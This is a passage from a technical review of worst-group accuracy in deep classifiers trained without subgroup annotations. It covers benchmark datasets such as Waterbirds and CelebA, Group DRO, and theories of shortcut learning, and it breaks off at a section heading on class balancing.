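# Worst-group performance of deep classifiers trained without subgroup annotations

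## What worst-group accuracy measures and what it means to lack annotations

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers fit its parameters to labelled training examples, then measure its accuracy on test examples not used in training. Because accuracy is an average over all test examples, a network can be right on 95% of them and still be wrong on most members of a subgroup, if that subgroup is small. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. Computing it requires a label for each example's subgroup, which most datasets lack. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to raise WGA without these labels.

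Many of these failures come from spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most "butterfly" pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also show flowers. They also cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

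### Waterbirds and the basic terms

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, Waterbirds, an image dataset built around a known spurious correlation. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

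A group is the set of examples that share a class label $y$ and an attribute value $a$. Here the attribute is the background, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which infers groups from heatmaps of what a network attends to, lists the group sizes. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports how an ordinarily trained network did on each group.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
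|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

Waterbirds on land are the smallest training group. Several papers, including one by Kirichenko and colleagues, list the same four training counts with the two bird classes swapped, which makes landbirds on water look like the smallest group.

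For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test examples, the group accuracy and the WGA are

$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}_g(f),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. In the table the WGA is 72.6%.

The average accuracy depends on the mix of groups. The four accuracies average 97.3% when weighted by the training counts, which is the figure Liu and colleagues give. They average 85.9% when weighted by the test counts, because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues used the training weights in their reports, and averages on Waterbirds are comparable only between papers that use the same weights. A rule based only on the background would score 95% on the training images and have a WGA of zero.

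Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ increases as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. Training uses it in place of accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The formula does not use group labels.

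A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the task is about, such as the background, is a spurious attribute or shortcut. A core feature, such as the shape of the bill, defines the class and predicts it in every group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the distinction exact by treating an input as a product of core features $x_{\mathrm{core}}$ and attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

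$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which is assumed to stay the same between training and use, and the last is how common the class is. The middle factor equals 1 when the attribute adds no information about the class beyond what the core features provide. A shortcut makes this factor much larger than 1 for some label in the training data, although it would be 1 in the test data. The shortcut is strong in Waterbirds, where waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but 85% of those with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background.

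A classifier can also do badly on a group without relying on a shortcut. Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from attribute imbalance (some attribute values are rare in the training data), class imbalance (some classes are rare) and attribute generalization (some attribute values are missing from the training data). Real datasets often mix several of these.

A group is a majority group if the shortcut gives the right label for its examples, and a minority group otherwise. Waterbirds on water are therefore a majority group, even though landbirds on land outnumber them three to one.

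Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst, can be measured without group labels. Because the accuracy on a class is a weighted average over the groups inside it, worst-class accuracy can never be lower than WGA, and the gap between them depends on the proportions of the groups. With the accuracies in the table, worst-class accuracy is about 84% on the balanced test set. On data with the skewed proportions of the training set, it would be 95%, which would almost hide the low accuracy on waterbirds on land.

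### The other datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, report that 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. The terms "majority" and "minority" fit less neatly here than on Waterbirds, since the largest group is women who are not blond. Accuracy is lowest for blond men, who have 1,387 images in the training set and only 180 in the test set.

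MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing"). Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions. The worst group is not always the smallest. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, ERM had its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on neutral pairs with a negation, and reached 80.4% on entailed pairs with a negation, which are rarer.

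In CivilComments, the classifier labels comments from online forums as toxic or non-toxic. The attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or LGBTQ. One comment can mention several identities, so the usual 16 test groups overlap. Group DRO, the annotation-based method described below, needs groups that don't overlap, so researchers train it on four coarser groups defined by the toxicity label and whether the comment mentions any identity.

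CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays from Stanford's medical centre. Yang and colleagues use it to predict whether an image shows any pathology, with groups formed from race and gender. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses two tabular clinical datasets. GRACE is a multinational registry of patients hospitalised with acute coronary syndrome, in which some combinations of age and gender are rare. MIMIC-IV holds electronic health records from intensive care, and its rare groups are combinations of race and gender.

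The counts below come from Yang and colleagues. The last column is the normalized mutual information between attribute and label, which is 0 when the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 when it determines the label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group | Attribute–label dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 (1.2%) | 0.67 |
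| CelebA | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 (0.9%) | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 (0.7%) | 0.04 |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 31,282 | 1,003 (0.7%) | 0.02 |
| CheXpert | 167,093 | 51,606 | 506 (0.3%) | below 0.001 |

Waterbirds, the dataset with reported results for nearly every method, is unusual because it is tiny and its shortcut is far stronger than any other in the table. A method that works by detecting a strong shortcut can succeed more easily there than on CheXpert, where the groups differ mainly in size.

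### Group DRO, the annotated reference

To judge what a method achieves without group labels, one needs to know what is possible with them. The usual reference is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), in the form Sagawa and colleagues gave it for deep networks. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss on group $g$. ERM weights each $L_g$ by the group's share of the data. Group DRO prepares for any mix of the groups, including the least favourable:

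$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the sum is linear in $q$, so the worst mix puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss.

Training on only the worst group at each moment tends to be unstable, as the worst group keeps changing. The algorithm therefore keeps a running weight for every group and adjusts it gradually:

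1. Start with equal weights.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta_q$ a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$, scaled by $q_g$.

With $\eta_q=0.1$, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by about 22% before rescaling, while a loss near zero barely changes it. Groups with persistently high loss come to dominate the updates. In practice, the algorithm works on small batches of examples, and the time per epoch (one pass through the data) differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. The convergence proof covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to deep networks.

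Fixed weights do not fully substitute for Group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, WGA on MultiNLI was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size, and weights based on size don't account for that.

The Group DRO objective alone achieves little on a large network, because the network can fit every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the objective has little left to reduce. On CelebA, with standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, but both had a WGA of 41.1% on the test set. Both failed to generalize from the worst group's few training examples to new ones.

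The remedy was strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One form is a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ on large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds, which made some loss of accuracy unavoidable. With ERM, the loss fell on the rare groups, and WGA on Waterbirds dropped to 21.3%. Group DRO maintained accuracy on those groups and reached 84.6%. Stopping the training early had a similar effect, and on MultiNLI it helped while the penalty did not.

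A further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, on the reasoning that small groups generalize worse. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised WGA on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, the comparison with ERM came out as follows.

| Dataset | ERM average | ERM WGA | Group DRO average | Group DRO WGA |
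|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Later papers cite these WGA figures as the target for methods without annotations, and Liu and colleagues call Group DRO an oracle that sets an upper bound on the performance of such methods. Treating it as a strict bound is too strong. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned several methods in the same way, discarding data until all groups were equal in size gave 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for Group DRO, a gap within the noise.

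Imperfect annotations can also improve worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender annotation with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Which annotations a method uses

Model selection comes between training and testing. Engineers train many versions of a network with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the penalty $\lambda$ or the number of epochs, and keep the version that scores best on a separate validation set. The group information available to a method therefore depends on whether the training set has group labels and whether the validation set does.

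| Training groups labelled | Validation groups labelled | Use of the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In the training objective and in model selection | Group DRO |
| No | Yes | In model selection, sometimes also to fit part of the network | Just Train Twice |
| No | No | None; class labels have to serve | ERM selected by worst-class accuracy |

Papers often describe the middle row as training "without group annotations", which is true only of the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's errors. On Waterbirds, it reached a WGA of 86.7% when Liu and colleagues selected its settings by WGA on annotated validation data, and 62.5% when they selected by average accuracy. Almost the whole gain depended on labels that the training procedure did not use. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method in their comparison,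 including plain ERM, needed an annotated validation set for its best results. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that requiring one defeats the purpose of inferring groups automatically.

The middle row also covers two different uses of the validation labels. JTT uses them only to compare trained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the network's final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, so the labels affect that layer's weights.

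Even the bottom row can contain some hidden group information. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, and they warn that a validation set split off from ordinary data would be as skewed as the training set. Someone who selects a model by worst-class accuracy on the balanced set uses no group labels, but still benefits from the designers' knowledge of the groups. The test set needs group labels in every row, because WGA can't be computed without them.

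Labels are missing for several reasons. The most obvious is cost, since an annotator for CivilComments has to check every comment for every identity. Validation sets are two to ten times smaller than training sets on the common benchmarks, which makes the middle row appealing. Privacy is another reason, since hospitals and companies may be unable to collect or share data on race, religion or sexual orientation. Existing labels may also be noisy. Pezeshki and colleagues add that labels reflect the annotators' own biases, and the pattern that misleads a network may be one no human would notice.

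The hardest case is a group nobody has thought of. Gourabathina and colleagues give two examples. In medical imaging, a model can do well on a broad disease label but fail on a rare subtype within it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment kept altering which patient groups mattered. No annotation budget, however large, can identify all such groups in advance. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore also test methods when only some of the tested groups are known at selection.

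Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across the three rows of the table. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, with over 10,000 trained models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, kept the best on validation data and retrained it with three random seeds. Their main results are for the bottom row, where algorithms that need group labels receive class labels instead. In those results, Group DRO scores 73.1% on Waterbirds, but it balances landbirds against waterbirds with no information about backgrounds, so this score is not comparable to the 91.4% above.

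## Why training for average accuracy fails minority groups

A rule based only on the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly (95.0%), and its 240 errors are all the images in the two minority groups. The background also accounts for most of the possible reduction in training loss. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The lowest average loss achievable on these images is 0.54 using only the class frequencies and 0.17 using the background as well, a reduction of 69%. Also using the bird's appearance can lower the loss by at most the remaining 0.17.

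This arithmetic does not fully explain the failure, because the bird determines the label. A classifier that used only the bird could get all 4,795 images right with a loss near zero, so it would beat the background rule on ERM's objective. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) points out that many earlier theories assumed a core feature that only partly predicts the label. Under that assumption, a shortcut adds information as long as the test data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind, in which some reliance on the shortcut can lower the test loss. It is harder to explain why networks learn the background when the bird alone is enough to predict the label.

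### Simple features come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions before complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made it measurable with datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one dataset, the first coordinate needs only one piece, a single threshold, while every other coordinate needs four because the classes alternate in five bands.

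Networks of several architectures used only the first coordinate, which was the simple one. Shuffling its values across the test examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the other coordinates had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Without the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex ones, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them. An image version of the experiment stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

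Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature noisy, so that it alone could give at most 95% accuracy, about as much as the background gives in Waterbirds, while the complex features still gave 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the noisy feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties. Simplicity bias therefore reduced average accuracy too. These datasets exaggerate the contrast between simple and complex features, since no real background is as simple as one threshold.

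The shape of the loss helps explain why a network that learns the simple feature first can keep relying on it. For a label $y=\pm1$ and a network output $f(x)$, the margin is $m=y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the network has used the background to reach a margin of 5 on the majority images, each of them contributes about 1/75 as much as it did at first. Those images also show birds, but their remaining gradient is too small for the network to learn much about the birds from them.

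*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network approximated as linear in its parameters. In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two crescents of points. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal direction. Longer training, dropout, weight penalties and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

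The linear approximation leaves out how a network's features change during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a similar result without this approximation in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They studied a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on one batch of examples at a time. The label is the XOR of two input coordinates, meaning that it depends on whether they differ, and neither coordinate predicts it alone. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, which form the minority.

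Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates. Its large margins then suppress the growth of the core feature. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority as $d$ grows.

The theorem applies only to extreme correlations, where the minority's share $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. If $\lambda$ stays constant, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 2.9 for a minority of 5%. The minority examples are still badly misclassified at that point, so they supply enough gradient for the core feature to grow. In simulations with larger $\lambda$, several neurons learned the XOR around step 500. The network finished with separate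 neurons for the two features, and the shortcut never disappeared. In an idealized version with one neuron, the core feature grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate is 0.28 for a minority of 5% and 0.09 for one of 1%, so a smaller minority delays the core feature considerably.

How strong a shortcut must be to win depends on both its size in the input and its reliability. For a linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the condition

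$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. The factor $2\alpha-1$ appears because the examples that contradict the shortcut cancel part of its initial gradient. At $\alpha=0.95$, the shortcut has to be only 11% stronger than the core feature. At $\alpha=0.75$, it has to be twice as strong. In tests on synthetic data, the highest loss among minority examples changed at the predicted boundary.

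It is less clear whether the randomness of small batches helps. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models each training example as a player that reinforces one part of the network. It concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar used SGD and their networks still learned the shortcut, but their batches were large (5,000 examples for inputs with 100 coordinates), so the gradients contained little noise. Shah and colleagues searched over batch sizes, and their networks still did not rely on the core features.

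### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat training as compression. For $N$ examples, the cost of a classifier $p$ is the number of bits needed to describe it, $L(p)$, plus the bits needed to record the labels with its help:

$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right].$$

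A classifier based on the core feature takes more bits to describe but saves some on every example. It gives a shorter total description when $N$ exceeds the extra bits divided by the saving per example. On Waterbirds, a perfect bird classifier would save 0.24 bits per image compared with a background classifier, or about 1,170 bits over the whole training set. An ideal compressor would therefore switch to the bird only if the bird classifier took at most 1,170 more bits to describe. Pretraining may reduce the number of extra bits, because a pretrained network already contains much of the description.

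Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and colour served as the shortcut. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was noisier, as the theory predicts, but they switched gradually.

More data did not always help, because a larger dataset can remove a simple shortcut but introduce a complicated one. In a second set of experiments, the images also carried watermarks that were harder to learn than the digit's shape but more predictive. Networks relied on the shape when trained on datasets of intermediate size, and on the watermarks when the dataset had enough examples for them to be learned.

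### Memorizing the exceptions

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, every training step draws new examples, so the network has nothing to memorize. But ordinary training reuses the same 240 minority images in every epoch, and a large network can fit each one using details found in no other image, such as the position of a particular branch.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the effect of this difference. Their inputs had a core feature and a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of the training examples. They scaled up the shortcut by a factor of five so that the model would learn it sooner. Some versions also had noise coordinates that differed between examples. Without the noise, the model first used the shortcut, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and did well on new minority examples. With the noise, the model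 fitted the minority examples through their individual noise values. Its training loss reached zero before it had learned the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

A theorem for linear models gives the same two outcomes. As the dataset grows, test accuracy tends to 100% if there is no noise, but if there are many noise coordinates and the shortcut is strongly scaled, the prediction on a new example almost always follows the shortcut.

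Bayat and colleagues conclude that a shortcut alone does not always cause poor generalization, and that the damage comes from combining it with memorization. The XOR theorem limits this conclusion, since minority accuracy there falls to zero without any memorization. However, the theorem covers a limited number of training steps and a vanishing minority, while Bayat and colleagues analyse a model that has finished training on data with a fixed proportion of minority examples.

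Bayat and colleagues also found direct evidence of memorization on Waterbirds. They estimated how much including an image in the training set raises the predicted probability of its correct label. Under ERM, the increase was larger for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water. This is consistent with the CelebA result of Sagawa and colleagues, whose networks fitted the worst group's training images but failed on most of its test images.

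*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that enlarging a network well beyond the point where it fits all its training data can raise the error on minority groups, even as the average error falls. The effect depended on the ratio of majority to minority examples and on how clearly the input revealed the shortcut. According to the paper, this happens because training favours solutions that memorize few examples. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize every example on which that feature misleads, which can be a larger number.

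Larger models did worse on minority groups when training gave those groups extra weight, whereas plain ERM did badly on them at every size, so this finding is narrower than it is often taken to be. Pham, Chan and colleagues, in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, likewise note that the popular belief that large networks harm worst-group performance rests on studies with labelled subgroups.

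### Margins and skewed data

When a model can fit every training example, many parameter settings give almost zero loss, and the training procedure determines which one the model reaches. For a linear classifier on linearly separable classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

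Nagarajan and colleagues used this fact to study tasks that should be easy, where the core feature is fully predictive and the shortcut takes only two values. In the simplest such task, with four data points, one for each group, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Something else in the data must therefore explain the failures in practice. The researchers identified two causes, geometric skew and statistical skew, and showed that linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut in these tasks when both are absent.

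Geometric skew arises when the core feature is spread over many dimensions, as a bird's shape is spread over many pixels. Separating more points then takes a longer weight vector. A classifier can keep the vector shorter by using the shortcut for the many majority examples and the other dimensions only to correct the few exceptions. When Nagarajan and colleagues gradually strengthened the correlation between handwritten digits and a two-valued "colour" in the training data, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on data with the colours reversed fell steadily.

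Statistical skew is a matter of training time and affects even the four points. Let $w_c$ be the weight on the core feature, $w_s$ the weight on the shortcut and $B$ the size of the shortcut's values. Majority examples, a proportion $p$ of the data, have margin $w_c+Bw_s$, and minority examples have margin $w_c-Bw_s$. With the loss $e^{-m}$, which cross-entropy approaches at large margins, the gradient on $w_s$ is zero when

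$$p\,e^{-(w_c+Bw_s)}=(1-p)\,e^{-(w_c-Bw_s)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Bw_s=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.95$, the shortcut's contribution $Bw_s$ settles at 1.47. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. At a learning rate of 1, it needs more than five million steps to become ten times as large as $Bw_s$. The classifier classifies all four points correctly long before that, but an unusually strong background in a test image could still flip its prediction.

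The failure can occur even when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. One input coordinate was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of the examples and was ten times as large. The rest were random noise. The model fitted all the training data, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On new data, it was right on about 90% of the examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it did not.

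The reason is again the length of the weight vector. A classifier that uses only the core coordinate needs a weight of 1. A weight of about 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect on the majority, because the shortcut is ten times larger. The shortcut points the wrong way for the exceptions, but the model can correct for this using their noise. In $d$ dimensions, this correction raises the margins of the exceptions in proportion to $d$, but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to $\sqrt d$. With 10 exceptions among 10,000 examples and 3,000 noise coordinates, the shortcut and the correction together have a squared length below 0.1, compared with 1 for the core coordinate. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise dimensions.

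They also prove that, with fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier that gives every example the same margin must use the core feature alone. A shortcut cannot produce equal margins because it raises margins in one group and lowers them in the other. This result motivates losses that penalize margins above a threshold, which requires no group labels.

These proofs concern linear models and do not transfer directly to deep networks. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on their banded data learned boundaries with small margins in the input space, even though combining all the features would have given larger ones. A bias towards large margins therefore can't be the whole explanation, and simplicity bias is a separate cause.

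### Why extra weight on rare groups fades

If ERM neglects small groups, an obvious remedy is to weight their examples more heavily. To give the Waterbirds groups equal influence, each waterbird on land would need 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. This changes the early part of training, but the effect fades in a model that can fit everything. At large margins, an example with weight $c$ has a loss of about

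$$c\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log c)}.$$

Weighting an example by $c$ therefore acts like reducing its margin by a fixed $\log c$ (4.1 for a weight of 62). Margins grow without limit as the loss approaches zero, so this shift matters less the longer training continues. In the experiment of Puli and colleagues, a loss of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to margins of about 21. In the limit, a linear model trained on separable data reaches the same max-margin classifier with or without weights. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* uses this result to explain why reweighting fails in large models. Byrd and Lipton had reported in 2019 that the effect of weighting fades during the training of deep networks.

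The weights regain their effect if something keeps the margins small. A penalty on large parameters does this by limiting their growth, so the solution depends on the weights however long training lasts. Early stopping ends training while a shift of 4.1 is still large compared with the margins. Consistent with this, Group DRO needed a strong penalty or early stopping to beat ERM by much. Discarding majority examples, by contrast, can change the max-margin classifier itself, because the discarded examples no longer have to meet any margin requirement.

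### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift, and the three besides shortcuts distort their decomposition of $P(y\mid x)$ in different ways. Attribute imbalance, like shortcuts, acts through the attribute factor, but it makes the classifier less confident on examples with the rare attribute value. Class imbalance acts through $P(y)$ and shifts predictions towards the common classes. With unseen attributes, $P(a\mid y,x_{\mathrm{core}})$ is zero in training for some value that occurs in the test data, so the classifier has to recognize the core feature in a setting absent from training.

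The table lists the kinds that Yang and colleagues assign to their 12 datasets, along with worst-group accuracy (WGA) when neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels. The last column shows the highest score any method reached on each dataset, so the gains look somewhat larger than any single method would produce.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
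| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 61.8% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% |
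| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | 68.6% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| NICO++ (photographs) | Attribute and class imbalance, unseen attributes | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG (photographs) | Unseen attributes | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| Living17 (photographs) | Unseen attributes | 27.7% | 33.1% |

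Yang and colleagues conclude that methods without annotations consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance, gain little on attribute imbalance, and make no progress on unseen attributes. The evidence is stronger for class imbalance than for spurious correlations. Every gain above six points comes from a dataset with class imbalance, while the gain is three points on MetaShift, the only dataset that has just a spurious correlation. This is unsurprising, because methods that need groups balance the classes when they have no group labels. Balancing classes helps blond men in CelebA because they belong to the rare class. On Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting, the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues, reached 89.0%, but no other method exceeded 77.5%.

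The part of the network that needs correcting also depends on the kind of subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues rebalanced the training data separately for each network's feature extractor and its final classifier. Rebalancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but had no effect under attribute imbalance. Rebalancing the feature extractor raised WGA by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly reduced it under the other kinds. Neither change helped with unseen attributes. Ordinary training thus seems to produce usable core features even when a shortcut is available, but poorer features for rare attribute values.

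Equal group sizes would not remove every performance gap. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm a group even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the network. Some of the poor performance on rare groups may therefore come from the difficulty of their examples, which corrections based on group counts cannot fix.

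Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that how much a shortcut matters depends on how easily the network can learn the attribute and how hard the intended task is, as well as on the correlation between attribute and label. They compare an ERM model with one trained on examples weighted by the inverse of their group's size. Their statistic $K$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the reweighted model makes the correct labels in the worst test group than the ERM model does. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, although attribute and label are much more closely related in Waterbirds. It is slightly negative for MultiNLI, ImageNetBG and NICO++, so a shortcut is probably not what makes those datasets hard. CheXpert scores 1.35 even though its attributes carry almost no information about the label. Weighting by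 group size also corrects class imbalance, so that score probably reflects the rarity of one class more than any shortcut.

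## Baselines that do not try to find the groups

The simplest baseline is ordinary training (ERM) with well-chosen settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and kept the best on annotated validation data. ERM then reached a WGA of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. It had scored lower in earlier experiments, with 72.6% on Waterbirds for Liu and colleagues and 41.1% on CelebA with the standard settings of Sagawa and colleagues. A new method can therefore seem to gain 10 points or more only because its developers tuned ERM less thoroughly.

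The other baselines change the training objective without inferring any groups. Class balancing uses the class labels, while worst-case losses use only each example's loss.

### Class balancing

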